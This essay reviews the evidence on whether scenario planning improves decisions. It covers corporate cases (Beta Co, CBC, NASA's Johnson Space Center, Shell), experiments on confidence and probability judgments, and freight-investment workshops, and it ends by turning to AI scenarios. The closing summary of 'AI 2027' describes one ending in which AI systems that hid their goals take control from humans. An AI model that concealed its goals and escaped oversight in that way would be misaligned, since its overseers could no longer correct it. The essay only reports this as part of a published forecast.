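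Kleiner now thinks he should have told them that Gruel was predetermined. That is easy to say after the crash, which is one reason to write the tests down early. If he had written in 1999 that Gruel was predetermined, readers could have checked his reasons, and he would have been as open to being proved wrong as any forecaster.

Defenders have a better reply to the charge, that a decision should be judged by how it was made. A drunk driver who gets home safely still made a bad decision. Wilkinson and Kupers go further and ask how anyone can determine in advance whether one decision is better than another, since its success depends on events that have not happened yet. Taken literally, this argument would also prevent them from saying that scenarios lead to better decisions. People routinely compare decisions in advance, and the managers in the South African example had good reason to prefer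 a staged factory before they knew who would govern the country.

The more modest version of the reply seems right to both methodologists and managers, but it requires someone to set a standard for a good process in advance.

Van der Heijden writes that scenario thinkers want to avoid having to say "We could have known" after a decision turns out badly. By this standard, an exercise fails if the organization is harmed by something it could have known about but its managers never discussed.

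A company could apply this standard by filing its scenarios and the minutes of its strategy meetings. Three years later, outsiders would list the events that had hurt the company most and check which of them its managers had considered. Almost anything looks knowable in hindsight. To limit this bias, the outsiders could collect the public warning signs at the start, before anyone knew which ones mattered. They should also count the false alarms, because a team could avoid ever having to say "We could have known" by discussing every possible disaster, which would waste a lot of its managers' time.

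Researchers can also design studies that could show scenarios failing. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* found no significant change in participants' views of their organizations' agility that could be attributed to scenario planning. But *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* finds surprisingly few rigorous evaluations and a great many success stories, which it calls "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint". If ten consultants each run an exercise, three go well and only those three consultants write articles, the method will appear to always work.

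### The company that already knew

Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) made the same complaint about success stories in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, then reported a failure of their own. They had run a scenario exercise for the senior managers of Beta Co, their name for a large company whose main product faced obsolescence.

The managers knew this before the exercise began. One of the nine said in an interview that if they went on as they were, "in 10 years from now we won't be here." But they were afraid of changing course, and one described the team as "talented amateurs" in the areas where it might diversify. Some thought the decision belonged to the board, and several thought there was no hurry.

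During the exercise, Beta Co concluded that new technology was bound to replace its product. It then tested its alternative strategies against the scenarios. None held up in every scenario, and the company carried on as before.

Hodgkinson and Wright explain this with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People examine their options carefully when they think the danger is serious, believe a better option may exist, and have enough time to look for it. If they lose hope of finding one, they relieve the stress by postponing the decision, passing it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of what they are already doing. At Beta Co the scenarios made the danger more vivid without offering a way to avoid it. Hodgkinson and Wright also think the chief executive set off group processes that made the avoidance worse.

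Wack thought companies fail to act because their managers' mental models are out of date. That does not fit this case well, since most of Beta Co's managers already saw the main threat but lacked a good response to it. The exercise may have improved their beliefs, since a manager who had thought the product would last another twenty years now had reason to doubt it, but it clearly failed to change their decision. How bad that was depends on whether a better strategy existed. If none did, it may have been sensible to keep selling the old product for as long as customers wanted it.

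*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) reported a success in reply to earlier work that Wright had co-written. The client, CBC Co, bottled whisky in Glasgow, and its managers mainly wanted to increase output by 25%. In the workshops they realized that the company was carrying other people's risks. It bore the cost of holding large stocks of bottles and labels, and it kept rearranging production for customers who ordered at short notice. The managers had thought of this flexibility as their great strength. They proposed that CBC should manage the supply chain for its whole parent group, and eighteen months later a director said that it had taken on that role.

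CBC passes the tests of changed beliefs and changed decisions, and interviews from before the workshops record its managers' initial views. The evidence for better results is weak. Wright and his co-authors argue that the new role should help CBC survive in the futures described in the scenarios, but CBC's managers wrote those scenarios themselves. Much of the insight was also about the present. One manager said ten years of his experience had been "blown away" in a discussion of how companies create value for customers, but a good outside speaker could have led that discussion without scenarios.

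The two cases produced a testable prediction. About 33% of the relevant remarks in Beta Co's interviews showed postponing, shifting responsibility or exaggerating, compared with 13% at CBC. Wright and colleagues suggest that consultants should ask the same interview questions beforehand to judge whether a scenario exercise is likely to succeed, meaning that the managers will debate their strategy seriously. In *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, O'Keefe and Wright later described another failure, in which a chief executive's aspirations prevailed despite strong pressure to rethink a fragile strategy.

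Three cases can suggest a rule like this but can't confirm it, especially when one researcher worked on all of them. A proper test would have consultants interview managers at perhaps thirty companies, write down which exercises they expect to fail, and then run all thirty. Without that, consultants could use "the client wasn't receptive" as another excuse when an exercise fails.

A serious debate is also a weak test of success. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a US transportation company whose senior managers had many spirited discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their vision formally. Van der Heijden would probably have liked the discussions, but they did the company little good if nothing followed from them.

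### NASA's rejected scenarios

In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston asked for a twenty-year strategy. The center had traditionally planned human spaceflight around whichever destination the president favored. A team of unconventional thinkers from outside the center's leadership wrote three scenarios, in which the center focused on managing programs, focused on running operations, or became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. González and Heracleous describe this case in a 2026 study, which Chermack and colleagues summarize.

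Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, again organized around destinations. But people at the retreat started discussing the integrator idea and continued to do so afterward. The center later formed alliances with industry, created the post of chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios' vocabulary. González and Heracleous conclude that a scenario exercise can prompt new thinking even when leaders reject it at first.

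Judged by the tests at the end of the retreat, the exercise would have been a failure. The later changes might reverse that verdict, but the center would probably have had to learn to work with companies anyway. In 2006 NASA also began paying private companies to develop spacecraft that could take cargo to the International Space Station. It retired the space shuttle in 2011, and in 2020 SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the station.

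The borrowed vocabulary is better evidence of influence, because people presumably got the words from the scenarios, but it doesn't show that they decided anything differently. A researcher could look for budget decisions that cited the integrator idea before national policy changed, or compare Johnson with another NASA center that faced the same pressures without the scenarios. The study draws on the experience of a researcher with more than three decades inside NASA, who would know about conversations outsiders never hear of but might struggle to be neutral about them.

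Claims about seeds also need a deadline. The team could have said in 2006 that it expected at least one formal partnership to grow out of the integrator scenario by 2010. With no deadline, any later event that resembles the scenario counts as a success, and the planners can always say that the seed needs more time.

No private company had put a person in orbit by 2006, and SpaceX's first rocket had failed that March. The leaders could reasonably have given commercial human spaceflight a 10% chance of succeeding within twenty years. But a 10% chance that the center would lose its central role still deserved some of its attention. On this view, the leaders' mistake was to stop thinking about the possibility because it was unlikely, and the scenario could have corrected that without convincing anyone that it would come true.

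### Shell after the embargo

Shell has the longest record of any company that uses scenarios. By 2013 its planners had completed 34 rounds of global scenarios and updates, and top managers had nearly shut the operation down at least three times.

Cornelius and colleagues credit the scenarios after 1973 with anticipating the slow growth that followed the oil shock, the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, European integration and the collapse of the Soviet Union. They also list what the planners missed or underestimated, including the rise of China, the backlash against globalization and the new scale of terrorism.

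Some of the hits were closer than others. "Next Wave", a scenario from the early 1980s, suggested that oil could fall to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. The price fell further than that in 1986 and was back at about $18 the following year. The Soviet case is a looser match. The 1982 scenario "Devolution" had Central and Eastern Europe opening up gradually because it needed technology and consumer goods, but the actual change was much more abrupt.

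A list of scenarios that came true also means little unless someone counts all the scenarios written. A team that writes three scenarios, in which the oil price rises, stays the same or falls, will always have one that comes true. Readers can judge the team's skill only if it said which outcome it thought more likely, and Shell's planners generally avoided doing so.

Insiders make more modest claims about the work. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed nearly all the surviving veterans and found no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, even in the 1970s. They think scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, but that the global ones helped only indirectly. They cite the historian Keetie Sluyterman, who thinks Shell was perhaps quicker than its competitors to recognize changes such as the rise of China. Someone could at least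 check that claim by comparing the dates on which the companies first acted.

Shell also ignored some of its own scenarios. Kleiner thinks heeding them might have saved the company from some very costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and from the Brent Spar affair. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage facility, in the North Sea, but had to give up after protests and a consumer boycott. Six years earlier its planners had written "Sustainable World", a scenario in which the environment dominated politics. The people responsible for the Brent Spar either had not absorbed that scenario or did not connect it with their decision.

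Wilkinson and Kupers give a more favorable account of the same subject. In the mid-1980s Shell's chairman, Lo van Wachem, told the scenario team to start considering sustainability. Over several years the work shaped opinion in the company, and Shell's 1998 sustainability report was one of the first in which a major energy company acknowledged the challenge of climate change. The scenarios may have helped, but the idea came from the chairman, and the Brent Spar boycott, which happened before the report, could also have changed minds.

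Van der Heijden concedes that, except in "a few celebrated cases", clear evidence that scenarios improved Shell's performance has been hard to find. He adds that Shell was no less enthusiastic for this, because it believed a better strategic conversation was valuable in itself. Critics could take this as proof that no evidence would have changed Shell's mind.

However, the missing evidence doesn't show that scenarios had no effect. If they raised the chance that a large investment paid off from 50% to 60%, the improvement would be worth billions to an oil company. But to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, a researcher would need nearly 400 investments made with scenarios and nearly 400 made without. No single company could supply that many under comparable conditions. Shell's record is therefore compatible with a valuable effect, a small one or none, and the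 managers who kept paying for scenarios were relying on their own impressions.

### Do scenarios help companies, or do strong companies use scenarios?

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared many companies in 2001 and found that those using scenario planning tended to have faster growth, a higher return on capital and higher profits. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the study's design could not rule out that stronger companies were more likely to use scenarios in the first place.

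An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 strong companies, which grow by 10% a year, and 100 weak ones, which grow by 2%. Scenarios do nothing for either. Strong companies have money to spare for planners, so 60 of them use scenarios, while only 20 of the weak ones do. The average growth rates are:

Companies that use scenarios: (60 × 10% + 20 × 2%) ÷ 80 = 8%

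Companies that don't: (40 × 10% + 80 × 2%) ÷ 120 ≈ 4.7%

The companies that use scenarios grow much faster, even though the scenarios are worthless. The same would happen if good managers ran their companies well and also liked scenarios.

Following the same companies for years, before and after they took up scenarios, would help. Phadnis and colleagues say this is rarely possible because companies often do not publicize how they plan. They add that planners work in such personal ways that two companies "using scenarios" may be doing different things. Researchers can avoid these problems by using a simulation. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson used a business game to track players' beliefs, their choice of strategy and whether that strategy won. But a game has a known winning strategy, unlike the situation Shell's managers faced.

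Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz as a sign that the evidence is growing. It found that formal efforts to study the future help companies notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. These are sensible things to ask about, but it is hard to tell from a survey whether a company notices change sooner or merely believes it does.

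If the law makes every company use scenarios, strong companies no longer select themselves into the group that uses them, and researchers can study what happens when the rule comes in. But a company can obey the rule without thinking very hard. Wade and colleagues (2026), whose study Chermack and colleagues also summarize, read the public reports of 24 major Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. Many treated their climate scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most gave few details of how they had built the scenarios, what they had assumed or how the results had informed their strategy, and only some could point to concrete changes in investments, business models or risk management.

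The companies' scenarios also used different temperatures, data and assumptions, so investors could not easily compare them, and a company could choose the scenarios in which it looked best. Some companies hired consultants to do the analysis, so their own managers may have learned less from it.

Vague public reports probably mean that little changed inside a company, because companies have a strong incentive to tell investors about a good decision on climate risk. Still, a board might have changed its plans because of a scenario and kept quiet for commercial reasons. *Early climate disclosures lack quantification and strategy, analysis finds* (Partis, 2026) also describes weak reporting, in 33 disclosures under Australia's mandatory rules. Most of the companies declared serious climate risks, but few had strong strategies to deal with them or put the risks into financial figures. The analysis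 came from Environmental Resources Management, a consulting firm with an interest in finding that companies need help.

Wade and colleagues want clearer standards and propose six questions for managers, including what a scenario is for and how they will use it in decisions. A regulator could go further and ask each company to name in advance one decision that its scenarios might change, and to report a year later whether they did. This would fit the advice Australian directors already receive. The Australian Institute of Company Directors calls scenarios "decision tools, not forecasts" in the headline of *Climate scenarios* (2026). By that standard, scenarios that never affect a decision have failed, even if their temperature projections prove accurate.

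## Experiments on whether scenarios change judgment, and for better or worse

A company's records rarely show what its managers would have decided without scenarios. Researchers can test this by giving scenarios to some people but not others and comparing their answers, though few have done so. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, searched more than ten databases for studies of how scenarios affect thinking and ended up with 16 publications, two of them case studies. Students typically spent a day or less on the exercise, while professionals often spent about three months but usually had no comparison group.

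### Wider ranges and greater confidence

When people give a range for an unknown quantity, they usually make it too narrow, so the true figure falls outside it more often than they expect. Scenario planners hope that thinking through several futures will correct this overconfidence. Two early experiments on whether it does seemed to contradict each other.

Schoemaker reported the more encouraging result in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). MBA students picked strategic issues they cared about, such as a company's market share, and gave a forecast and a range for each. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. But the experiment had no control group, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, so the students may have become more cautious just from thinking about the question for longer. The effect also depended on the task. According to Crawford, students who wrote one-page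 scripts for both an extremely high and an extremely low outcome became less uncertain, which Schoemaker thought was because the extremes had lost credibility.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group. They had 186 psychology undergraduates read one short scenario, two or none, and then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and a second scenario that conflicted with the first did not reduce their confidence. However, the students spent less than 45 minutes on subjects they had no stake in. Nobody could yet check whether their extra confidence was a mistake, because the forecasts ran into the 2040s.

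Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring "confidence". Kuhn and Sniezek asked people how sure they were of a forecast and, separately, what range of values they thought possible, and the two answers can move in different directions. A manager might expect oil demand to grow by 7%, give a range of 6% to 8%, and rate his confidence at five out of nine. After reading two scenarios, he might widen the range to 4% to 9% but raise his rating to seven, because he can now give reasons for his forecast. Schoemaker would have recorded the wider range as a fall in confidence, while Kuhn and Sniezek would have recorded the higher rating as a rise. By Crawford's account, something like this happened in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, where two opposing scenarios made people more uncertain about the possible values and also more confident.

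The range probably matters more to a planner because it determines which futures a company prepares for. But a manager who feels surer of his forecast may stop looking for signs that it is wrong.

### Six products with no trend

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, measured accuracy as well as confidence. They gave 68 business students twenty weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. The figures were artificial and varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

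The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. One group saw only the sales figures. The second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the third read a strongly optimistic and a strongly pessimistic one. Students without scenarios missed the right answer by 16.9 units on average. Those with mild scenarios missed it by 24.3 units and those with strong ones by 23.4, so the scenarios made the errors about 40% larger. A commercial forecasting program missed by 10.7 units.

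People who look at a sales chart tend to give too much weight to the latest figure. Goodwin and colleagues think the scenarios made this worse. If last week's sales were high, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, and students ignored the pessimistic one.

The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. Students estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast. Even a perfect forecast had only about a 38% chance of coming that close for the three steadier products, and about a 20% chance for the others. In all three groups, the students' answers implied that demand typically varied by five or six units, but the true standard deviations were 12.5 for the steadier products and 25 for the others.

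This experiment could only show scenarios doing harm, because nothing in a scenario could help anyone predict random numbers. In a real company, a scenario might help by mentioning a competitor's new phone that has not affected sales yet. Forecasting next week's sales is also very different from the decisions that Wack and van der Heijden had in mind. But the result shows that an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario don't necessarily balance each other.

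*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* gives another reason to doubt that scenarios improve judgment. In its two experiments, people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts were more extreme when they had also seen the opposite scenario, which should have made no difference.

Using probabilities instead of scenarios isn't an easy cure for overconfidence either. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which participants predicted the results of sports games or other people's preferences. Some participants had to state how likely every possible outcome was. This usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. The result surprised the researchers, since considering every outcome should have reminded participants that they could be wrong.

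### A bias that shrank and a game that rewarded change

The results look better for scenarios when people build them properly and the researcher measures something other than confidence. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a board may approve an investment when told it has a 70% chance of success but reject it when told it has a 30% chance of failure. The participants were 252 graduate management students, who did a full scenario exercise, did part of one, used traditional strategic planning tools, or were in a control group that did none of these.

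Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, and it improved the quality of the students' decisions more than the traditional tools did. Crawford reports that the full exercise worked better than the partial one, which may have been no better than doing nothing. If so, people who only read a finished scenario may miss much of the benefit. The finding on framing is stronger than the one on decision quality because it rests on what the students chose. The students rated the quality of their decisions themselves, and people who have just spent a day on an exercise will probably want to think it helped.

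In a 2024 laboratory study, Healey and Hodgkinson examined whether people change strategy in time. Players ran a simulated business over several rounds, and at some point the strategy that had been working stopped working. Some players did an exercise in which they imagined different futures for their industry. They were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch to the winning one, which is the kind of change Wack wanted.

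The game rewarded switching, though, so any exercise that made players switch more readily would have looked successful. A fairer test would add a second version in which the old strategy recovers after a bad round, and check whether players who had imagined other futures gave it up too soon.

The exercise also helped less when a player had done very well with the old strategy. That may be one reason Wack had so little success with many of Shell's managers, for whom building for growth had nearly always worked.

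### Poker chips at the transportation department

Most of these participants were students, but Phadnis and colleagues worked with experienced people and real investments. They ran three workshops for American agencies that had to decide which roads, railways, ports and airports would serve freight over the next thirty years. The agencies picked participants who knew the region, including chief executives of trucking companies, transportation executives at large firms and government planners. The participants knew the agency would use their advice.

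The researchers prepared four scenarios, each with a 12-page brochure and a five-minute video of an invented newscast from November 2, 2037. A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire asking whether the agency should make each proposed investment and how sure the expert was. The researchers then assigned the experts to scenarios at random, making sure that each scenario had a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners.

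On the day, each group discussed its own scenario. Each expert then placed poker chips on a sheet to divide 100 points among the investments, according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and to veto between one and three that would be a waste of money. The experts then answered the original questionnaire again. After lunch, they watched the videos for all the scenarios, heard how each group had voted, and answered the questionnaire a third time.

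Study I took place at the Washington State Department of Transportation and covered 16 investments. Between the first and last questionnaires, experts changed their recommendation, their level of confidence or both in 189 of 343 judgments (55.1%). Study II took place at an ocean port and covered 15 investments, and 198 of 285 judgments changed (69.5%).

Average confidence hardly changed. In Study II it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. In Study I, experts gave 158 judgments with the highest level of confidence before the workshop and 157 after it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, 51 judgments had dropped from the highest level and 50 had risen to it. For example, five experts who had been highly confident that the state should invest in cargo airports in western Washington were less sure or opposed it afterward.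 Six others became highly confident about investing in the Columbia and Snake rivers.

So the workshops did not make experts less confident in general. That might be fine if their confidence shifted from their bad judgments to their good ones, but nobody can check this until the roads and ports have been in use for decades.

### What the missing control group would have shown

An expert who fills in the same questionnaire twice, a week apart, will change some answers even if nothing has happened in between. On the seven-point confidence scale in Study II, someone who feels about 80% sure might tick "80–90%" once and "70–80%" the next time. If experts who never attended a workshop would have changed 40% of their answers this way, the workshop would account for only about 30 percentage points of the 69.5%.

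Phadnis and colleagues could not have a control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Their figures contain some hints that chance played a part. Study II had the finer scale and more changes, which is what one would expect if people were wavering between neighboring boxes. (The investments and the experts also differed, so this is only a hint.)

A control group would also have helped separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the rest of the day. In Study I, recommendations in favor of investing fell from 274 to 249 out of 343. The scenarios may have exposed some weak proposals, but every expert had also just spent part of a morning with people who knew the region well, under instructions to veto at least one investment, which could have made them more critical. The best comparison group would have spent the same day discussing and voting on the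 same investments without scenarios.

### The pull of the assigned scenario

One part of the study does allow a comparison between groups, because experts were randomly assigned a scenario and so should have started with similar opinions. The table covers the 288 of 404 judgments in Study II that changed between the first questionnaire and the second, which experts answered after working with only one scenario.

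| How the investment fared in the expert's scenario | Judgments that changed | Became more favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 39 (63%) |
| Neither useful nor wasteful | 156 | 75 (48%) |
| Wasteful | 70 | 22 (31%) |

Experts tended to move toward investments that did well in their scenario and away from those that did badly. But the questionnaire asked what the agency should do over the next thirty years, not what it should do if that scenario came true, and the experts had no reason to think their scenario was the most likely. They might well have given the agency different advice if they had read a different scenario.

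Some of this movement may have been reasonable. An expert who realizes from a scenario that a port would be useless without a rail link has learned something useful in any future. But an expert who learned only that the port does badly in one possible world should have changed his mind in proportion to the chance of that world, which nobody had told him. A planner who wanted support for the port could therefore have gained some by choosing scenarios in which trade booms.

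The scenario's influence was not very strong, however. More than half of all the changes concerned investments that did neither well nor badly in the expert's scenario, and these changes were split almost evenly between more and less favorable. If changes for the useful and wasteful investments had split in the same proportions, about 21 fewer judgments, or roughly 5% of the 404, would have moved in the direction the scenario suggested.

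The result is also partly circular, because the researchers counted an investment as useful or wasteful according to the vote of the group that discussed it. If one persuasive person turned the others against an airport, they would have voted against it and also rated it lower on the questionnaire, whatever the scenario. An independent panel could have rated the investments in each scenario beforehand.

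Other experiments found similar effects. Crawford describes a 2002 study by Lisa Sedor in which experts forecast higher company earnings when a scenario described plans to increase them, especially if the company had been losing money. Crawford's own experiments used short business stories that presented an organization as facing either a high or a low threat. Even small changes in the information biased how people thought about the organization's future.

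The usual remedy is to show people the whole set of scenarios, which the afternoon session was meant to do. Phadnis and colleagues do not report whether the influence of the morning's scenario had worn off by the end of the day.

Experts were least likely to change the judgments they were most confident about, although these most needed challenging. In Study I, working with one scenario changed only 36% of the judgments that experts had made with the highest confidence, compared with almost 70% of the rest. In Study II, the figure for judgments made with certainty was also close to 36%. This is partly because an expert who is already certain that the agency should build something can't become more favorable. Experts may also have dismissed scenarios that clashed with what they were sure of.

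In Study III, at the US Department of Transportation, 27 experts tended to choose more flexible ways of funding infrastructure after the workshop than before it. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, they chose among four options, ranging from paying for specific projects immediately to setting money aside without naming a project. They chose the least flexible option in 65% of cases before the workshop and 50% afterward. Support for giving money to a region without tying it to particular projects rose from 12% to 23%.

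This agrees with van der Heijden's advice to redesign a strategy so that it can cope with several futures. The evidence is weaker than the 351 pairs of answers suggest, because each expert supplied 13 pairs and the statistical tests treated all the answers as independent. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible, at the end of a day spent on uncertainty. A region that waits to choose its projects also waits longer for its bridge, a drawback of flexibility that the experts did not have to bear.

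### A likely story

A scenario persuades partly through its detail, and detail can mislead people about probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war in the Middle East within three years, and that a war would give oil a 60% chance of passing $5 a barrel. Without a war, the chance is 10%. Then:

War, and oil passes $5: 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%

Oil passes $5 for any reason: 12% + (0.8 × 0.1) = 20%

A person who hears "oil passes $5" may think of no particular reason for it and say 10%, but give 15% to "war breaks out and oil passes $5" because it sounds convincing. The second can't be more likely than the first, because war is only one of the ways the price could rise. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. Each added detail can make a scenario more believable while making it less probable. Wack used his three-miracles argument to warn his colleagues about the same error in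 their own hopes for cheap oil. Crawford reports that Schoemaker's students regularly committed the fallacy, giving a higher probability to an event with several causes than to an event with one.

A related problem is *unpacking*, which means splitting a broad possibility into specific ones and judging each separately. Suppose a manager says there is a 20% chance that oil will pass $5 and an 80% chance that it won't. A planner then asks him about three stories in which it does, one caused mainly by a war, one by exporters cutting production, and one by demand exceeding supply. Each sounds plausible, so he gives each 15%. The three add up to 45%, but he still thinks there is an 80% chance that oil will stay below $5, so his probabilities now total 125%.

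If he scales his estimates back to total 100%, the chance of expensive oil becomes 45 ÷ 125 = 36%. It has nearly doubled, although he may have learned nothing new about oil. The planner could also have split cheap oil into three stories that the manager rates at 35% each. The total would then be 150%, and the chance of expensive oil would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30%. So the number of stories on each side affects his estimate.

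In *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock reports two experiments, each about five weeks long, on whether scenarios change professionals' judgment. Experts judged how likely a country's situation was to stay much the same, improve sharply or deteriorate sharply, then worked through detailed scenarios and judged again. The second time, they gave the dramatic outcomes higher probabilities but didn't lower the others enough to compensate, so their totals exceeded 100%. Crawford notes that specialists were affected more than professionals from other fields. Perhaps the specialists knew enough to imagine the scenarios vividly.

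In another of Tetlock's experiments, experts considered how past events could have turned out differently. The probabilities they gave the separate alternatives added up to more than the probability they gave the whole set.

These experiments had no control groups, so they can't show exactly how much the scenarios changed the experts' beliefs. But they didn't need control groups to show that the experts' probabilities were incoherent. If someone's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 125%, at least one is too high, whatever that person believed beforehand.

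### One bias against another

Schoemaker suggested that the psychological benefit of scenario planning lies in using one set of biases to counteract another. Overconfident managers give too little weight to futures that differ from the one they expect. If a detailed story makes an unfamiliar future seem likelier than it is, through the conjunction fallacy, the two errors may partly cancel out.

This reply is sensible but incomplete. If the evidence supported a 40% chance of expensive oil, the manager who moved from 20% to 36% got much closer to the right estimate. But if the evidence supported 10%, his estimate was already too high and the scenarios made it worse. The method works only if the planner knows which way the manager is wrong and roughly by how much. Wack had studied the oil-producing countries closely enough to have a view on this, but someone who runs a two-day workshop for an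 unfamiliar company usually hasn't done comparable research.

Even if planners never ask for probabilities, their managers may still give the dramatic futures too much weight, and the managers won't see a total of 125% that would reveal the mistake.

Scenarios and probabilities can work together. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year. Some learned to reason about probabilities, while others learned to develop scenarios by questioning their assumptions, identifying the forces at work and considering the best and worst cases. The scenario group was also taught to make sure that their probabilities added up to 100%. Collins calls the program a rare case of training that helped people overcome their biases. A scenario team could add the same check with little effort by privately asking each manager for a rough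 set of probabilities and returning any set that doesn't add up to 100%.

Scenarios also reduced a bias in one of Tetlock's experiments. Experts made forecasts, waited up to five years for the outcome and then tried to remember what they had said. People in this position tend to think they saw the outcome coming. After working through scenarios of how things could have gone differently, the experts remembered their own uncertainty more accurately. This would help a company learn from a bad decision, since its managers would find it easier to tell what they could have known at the time.

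### Asking participants how it went

Thomas Chermack, who studied Wack's papers, and his colleagues instead give participants in real scenario projects a questionnaire at the beginning and again at the end. Crawford found that he was an author of all six before-and-after survey articles in her review.

Two of the surveys measured conversation and organizational learning, both of which van der Heijden wanted to improve. In *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of conversation quality and engagement*, Veliquette, Coons and colleagues (2012) repeated an earlier small-sample study. Participants rated their own conversation higher after the project, and their ratings improved moderately for personal skills and strongly for how they dealt with others. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions of Learning Organization Characteristics*, Haeffner, Leone and colleagues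 (2012) surveyed 133 people at ten American companies. Ratings rose on six of the questionnaire's seven measures of whether an organization learns.

Colleagues can judge better than the person himself whether he has become a better listener. Researchers could record a few ordinary management meetings before the project and six months after it, and have people who don't know which meetings came first count how often someone raises an objection and gets a proper answer. When they measure also matters, because van der Heijden's consulting unit at Shell had satisfied clients but found little trace of its methods two or three years later.

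Another survey, by Margaret Glick, Chermack and two colleagues, tried to measure mental models. According to Crawford, participants came to see their organizations as more efficient, more social, more like a system of connected parts and less political, but their view of the organization's finances did not change. These are opinions about the company itself, whereas Wack was mainly concerned with beliefs about the outside world. A manager could change every answer on this questionnaire without revising any of those beliefs.

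It isn't always clear that a change is for the better. In surveys of how people make decisions, participants reported that after scenario planning they relied more on intuition and less on rational analysis. They also reported that they avoided decisions less and made fewer on the spur of the moment, changes that are easier to see as improvements.

The best-designed survey, *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions of Creative Organizational Climate* (Chermack, Coons and colleagues, 2015), followed scenario projects at four organizations for three months and gave the same questionnaire to people at four similar organizations with no such project. Some ratings of the creative climate changed significantly in the organizations that used scenarios, and none did in the others. This makes it less likely that people simply give higher marks the second time they see a questionnaire.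 But the study did not assign organizations to use scenarios at random, and those that agree to a long planning project may already be trying to become more creative.

Two surveys found no effect. One measured employees' engagement with their work. The other, *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, followed 42 people at four organizations for about four months, without a comparison group. Participants rated how well their organization made strategy, noticed change, tested ideas and carried them out, on a scale from 0 to 6. None of the four average ratings moved by more than about 0.1. The researchers had planned for 45 people, but they could still rule out a change of more than about a third of a point.

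This result makes the favorable surveys somewhat more believable. The researchers ran the workshops, so participants might have felt some pressure to answer favorably about everything, but they didn't do so about agility. The result is weaker evidence on whether scenarios make companies quicker to respond, because participants filled in the second questionnaire at the end of the last workshop, before their organizations had a chance to respond to anything.

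## AI scenarios read as forecasts and as ways to change minds

Few people who make AI scenarios have measured their effects as carefully as the freight researchers did. Most of the evidence comes from what the makers wrote about their aims and what readers and participants said or did afterward. Those aims vary widely. The best-known AI scenario is openly a prediction, while the British government insists that its own set is not. In a third kind of work, the tabletop exercise, officials or company staff act out an AI crisis, usually without discussing how likely it is.

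| | "AI 2027" | UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 | Tabletop exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To predict accurately and start a broad conversation | To test and develop policies | To practice decisions and find gaps in preparation |
| Makers | Five authors, including forecasters and a former OpenAI researcher | Government scientists, with 13 departments and other public bodies | Research institutes, security agencies and AI companies |
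| Audience | Anyone | Mainly British policymakers | The people in the room |
| Probabilities | In forecasts published alongside the story | None, on purpose | Usually none |

### A story with dates in it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research. In mid-2025 the agents still bungle simple tasks. During 2027 they go from automating all of the company's coding to superintelligence, becoming much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. In one of the story's two endings, the company and the US government slow down and keep control. In the other, they race against China and lose control to AI systems that were hiding their goals.

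The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would follow from the previous one. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They added the hopeful ending only after they had finished the first one. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Unlike Shell's planners, they started from their best guess about what would happen.

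AI 2027 says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It also aims to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading, and it offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It treats these aims as compatible, because people who disagree with a concrete prediction can say where they disagree, and everyone can check later who was right. Wack valued something similar in his analysis of the oil producers, which let a skeptical manager point to the step he thought was wrong but did not require him to accept a date.

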